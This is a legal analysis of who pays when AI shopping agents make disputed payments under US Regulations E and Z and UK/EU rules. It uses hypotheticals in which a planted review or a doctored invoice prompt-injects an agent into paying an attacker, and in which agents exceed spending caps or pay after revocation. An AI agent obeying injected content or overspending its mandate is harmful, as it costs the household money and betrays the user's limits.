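Apparent authority can survive revocation. When a family dismisses its housekeeper, her actual authority to shop for them ends, but the grocer who has always charged her shopping to the family's account doesn't know she was dismissed. Under American common law, the family may have to pay for what she buys next week, because her apparent authority lasts until the grocer has reason to know that she no longer works for them.

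Inattention can also create apparent authority. In *DBI Architects v. American Express*, a 2004 appeals case published on FindLaw, both sides agreed that an employee had neither actual nor implied authority to use her company's card. The court held that the company had nevertheless given her apparent authority by repeatedly paying bills that listed her charges. A household that pays for its agent's purchases for months without reading the bills could weaken its case in the same way.

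### The American rules on unauthorised payments

For debit cards and bank accounts, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that is "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and that gives the consumer no benefit. Consumers who report one in time can lose at most $500.

But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or code to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* applies this to a relative or co-worker who exceeds their authority. If a neighbour borrows the household's debit card to buy milk and buys a $400 television instead, the household is liable for the full $400.

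In court, the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. This protects customers well against thieves but much less against their own AI agents, because the bank can often win by showing that the customer handed over the card.

Under Regulation Z, use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the user lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. If someone the cardholder authorised exceeds that authority, the cardholder pays until they notify the issuer. A cardholder can lose at most $50 to unauthorised use. They lose nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the card details, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*.

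The commentary also requires a credit card issuer to investigate reasonably before holding a customer liable, for example by comparing the purchase with the customer's past shopping or checking where the goods went. For the household, a $140 order sent to an unfamiliar address would be useful evidence, even if every signature was valid.

Goodwin considers the position between customers and banks "largely settled". In its view, people who share their account or card details with another person or an AI must accept the resulting payments, unless they had already told the bank that they had withdrawn permission or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. The firm sees disputes between users and agent providers as the open question.

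### Whether software fits the rules

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* calls this a significant grey area. A household that gave its card to an AI agent could argue that the exception for people who were given a card doesn't apply.

The trouble with this argument is that the main definition also requires a "person other than the consumer". If no such person made the transfer, it was never unauthorised in the first place. The household therefore has to find a person or company behind the payment, and the result depends on which one it finds:

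- If the agent is just the household's tool, like a web browser, the household made the payment and has to bear it.
- If the agent provider made the payment, it used access that the household had given it. The household is liable until it notifies the bank.
- If an attacker made the payment by controlling the agent, the household never gave that person access, so it should be protected.

Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI. Participants at the June roundtable disagreed about how much of a problem this is. Clifford Chance reports that several leaned towards treating agents as a development of existing technology, since the law has already accommodated automated trading. Others thought greater autonomy raised a new question about responsibility.

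### Four kinds of disputed payment

The table shows whether the household or its bank or card issuer would probably bear the loss. Either could then try to recover the money from the agent provider or the seller.

| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals the card details and uses them | Bank, apart from up to $500 | Card issuer | Bank, apart from a small excess in some cases |
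| An outsider tricks the agent into paying | Disputed | Disputed, but the household has a better argument | Disputed |
| The agent exceeds its limits | Household, until it notifies the bank | Household, until it notifies the issuer | Disputed |
| The agent buys the wrong thing within its limits | Household | Household, unless it has a valid claim about the goods | Household, apart from limited refund rights |
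| The agent pays after revocation, and the bank doesn't know | Household | Household | Disputed |
| The agent pays after revocation, and the bank knows | Bank, if the household got no benefit | Card issuer, if the household got no benefit | Bank |

### An outsider takes over the agent

If a thief copies the card details from the agent and uses them, the usual protection should apply, because the household didn't give the thief the card. Prompt injection is a harder case, because the agent makes the payment itself, using access the household gave it.

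Suppose an attacker plants a review that makes the agent spend $600 on gift cards for the attacker. If the agent paid by debit card, the bank would say that the agent exceeded its authority and the household is liable, while the household would say that the attacker initiated the payment. Regulation E's commentary on fraud doesn't quite fit, because it describes someone who obtained the card or code from the consumer, and this attacker never had either.

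Regulation Z's wording is more helpful because its commentary also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery", which seems to describe the planted review well. The issuer could still cite the separate comment about people who exceed their authority.

American banks have been trying to settle who bears the loss through their contracts. Citi's new terms treat everything a third-party agent does as the customer's own act, even if the agent has been hacked, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. PNC and Citizens have made similar changes. Wells Fargo also tells customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

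These clauses may achieve less than they appear to. The statute behind Regulation E doesn't let consumers sign away its protections, so if a hijacked payment is legally unauthorised, a clause calling it the customer's own act doesn't change that. The clauses could still discourage customers from asking for a refund. Regulators are examining whether banks are acting unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

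British law has a different gap. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster hides new bank details in an invoice, and the agent sends the money there. The bank can argue that the payment was authorised, because British law allows consent in advance. The business can answer that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not the fraudster.

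If the payment was authorised, the business might claim under Britain's scheme for reimbursing people whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers, which has been mandatory since October 2024 and covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. But the scheme defines a scam as a fraudster using dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software. The business could therefore lose under the rules on unauthorised payments because it had agreed to the payment, and under the reimbursement scheme because nobody had tricked it into agreeing.

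### The agent exceeds its limits

If the agent holds an ordinary card number and buys a $400 vacuum cleaner despite the $150 cap, a household in the United States has to pay the bank, as in the example of the neighbour's television. The overrun can also be small. Participants at the June roundtable discussed an agent with a £200 maximum that finds the right product for £202.

The household has a better argument if its bank runs the wallet and accepted the signed cap. In that case, the bank knew the agent had no authority to spend $400 and released the money anyway. But the test in Regulation E is whether the customer has told the bank that someone's transfers are "no longer authorized". That wording fits a payment on day 95, after a 90-day mandate expired, better than a payment that was never allowed. Nobody knows whether a signed limit counts as notice.

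The household can also bring a claim against the agent provider. Goodwin expects these claims to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that satisfies every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A precise mandate makes the vacuum cleaner case easy to resolve, but it doesn't help much with the flight because the traveller never stated the disputed condition.

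European and British law starts from the payer's consent and has no direct equivalent of Regulation E's exception for people who were given a card. Consent to payments of up to £150 doesn't naturally cover a payment of £400. The bank's record that somebody used the card correctly isn't necessarily enough to prove authorisation. The bank could instead argue that the customer was grossly negligent in giving the card details to an agent, and if that argument succeeded, the customer would bear the loss.

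### The agent buys the wrong thing

The $140 garden chair is within every limit, so the payment is authorised in all of these countries. The household can ask the shop to take the chair back or use any refund rights that come with the payment method. If neither works, the household keeps the chair and pays for it.

American Express goes further than the law requires. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. If the programme is affordable, other issuers may copy it. The programme would also produce data on how often agents buy the wrong thing and how often customers change their minds.

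The household might recover money from the provider if it could show that the provider was careless or took a secret payment from the shop. For a single chair, proving the claim would cost far more than the claim was worth.

### The agent pays after revocation

Pressing stop in the agent's app may not notify the bank, and under both American regulations the bank is the one that has to be told. If the agent makes a new $140 purchase on day 41 and the bank has not been told, the household bears the loss and has to seek compensation from the provider. If the household had also phoned its bank on day 40, the payment would normally count as unauthorised.

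Even then, the household must have received no benefit, so it has a strong claim over gift cards that went to an attacker and a weaker one over $40 of groceries that it received and kept.

A refund from the bank might not end the matter either. The shop didn't know about the revocation, so it could argue that the agent still had apparent authority to order and that the household owes it for the groceries. Someone who wants to end an agent's authority completely should tell the provider, the bank and the shops, and keep proof of when they did it.

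An order that the agent placed before revocation is different, because the agent had authority at the time. If the agent ordered on day 39 and the shop charges when it packs the delivery on day 41, the household would probably have to cancel under the shop's terms.

In the EU and Britain, payments made after the payer withdraws consent count as unauthorised, which favours the payer. It is unclear whether pressing a button in another company's app withdraws consent as far as the bank is concerned. Banks can agree a procedure for consent with their customers, so using the bank's procedure is safer.

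### Where the loss should fall

The new bank terms place most losses on the user. This gives people a reason to choose trustworthy agents and set low budgets. But a household can't inspect the model, and the household's losses may be too small to pursue. Suppose a fault costs each of a million households $5 a year, and the provider could fix it for $1 million. No household will sue over $5, but a provider that had to cover the full $5 million a year would fix the fault.

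At The Clearing House's panel, an enforcement attorney from New York said the provider should pay when software exceeds its instructions. There is a good case for this, because the provider chooses the model, can test it against attacks and can spread rare losses across all its customers. But a provider facing large claims might ask for approval before every purchase, or leave the market to a few companies that can afford the risk. Participants at the June roundtable suggested insurance for higher-value payments, which would let smaller providers compete if insurers could price the risk.

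If sellers bore the loss, they would check mandates carefully and might label recurring charges clearly. They already lose money when customers win card disputes. But a small shop can't tell whether a valid order came from a hijacked agent, and it could most easily avoid the loss by refusing all orders from agents.

Banks can monitor payments and act quickly on a revocation, so they should cover the loss when they ignore one. If they had to cover every bad purchase, they would probably block agents. Bank of America is already limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that agents authorise (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

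Companies can also share a loss. Britain's reimbursement scheme normally splits the cost equally between the bank that sent the money and the one that received it, so both have a reason to look for fraud. An equal split is simple, but it would make little sense when one company clearly caused the problem.

A better rule would place the loss on whoever was responsible for the check that failed. If a wallet releases $400 despite a $150 cap, the wallet company should pay. If the provider receives a revocation and doesn't act on it promptly, the provider should pay. The provider should also cover losses from successful prompt injection, because the user can do little to prevent it. The user should normally bear the loss when the agent simply makes a bad choice, as with the chair. The household could still claim from its bank first.

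Such a rule needs evidence, and the companies hold most of it. Lawmakers could therefore create a presumption that the user's version of events is correct whenever a company fails to produce records it should have kept. A provider that deleted its logs would then lose a dispute over whether somebody had hijacked its agent. This presumption would probably improve record-keeping faster than a technical standard that doesn't specify how long to keep records.

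### What would settle the law

The CFPB could fix this most quickly in the United States by revising its commentary on both regulations. The agency could state that the provider, rather than the software, is the "person" who initiates an agent's ordinary payments, and that an attacker who manipulates the agent initiates the resulting payment through fraud. It could also decide whether a spending limit registered with the bank counts as notice, and whether a revocation takes effect when the provider receives it or only when the bank does.

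A court could answer some of these questions sooner. The most useful case would involve a debit card customer whose agent was hijacked and whose bank's terms make customers responsible for hacks. If the court found the payment unauthorised, the bank could not rely on those terms in similar attacks. If it found that the agent had merely exceeded its authority, customers would need new legislation or better contracts to protect them. Neither ruling would decide who pays for an ordinary bad purchase.

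Lawyers already expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Federal banking agencies have left agentic AI out of their guidance, but attorneys general want Congress to make sure it is covered, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

Britain could close its gap with a short amendment extending the definition of a scam to cover the deception of software acting for a consumer. The Treasury has signalled that its new payments regulation will address agentic payments, so it will soon have a chance to make this change. It would also need to say whether consent to an agent's future payments includes payments that a fraudster caused. If consent doesn't include them, the bank would have to refund them as unauthorised, and the consumer wouldn't need the scam scheme.
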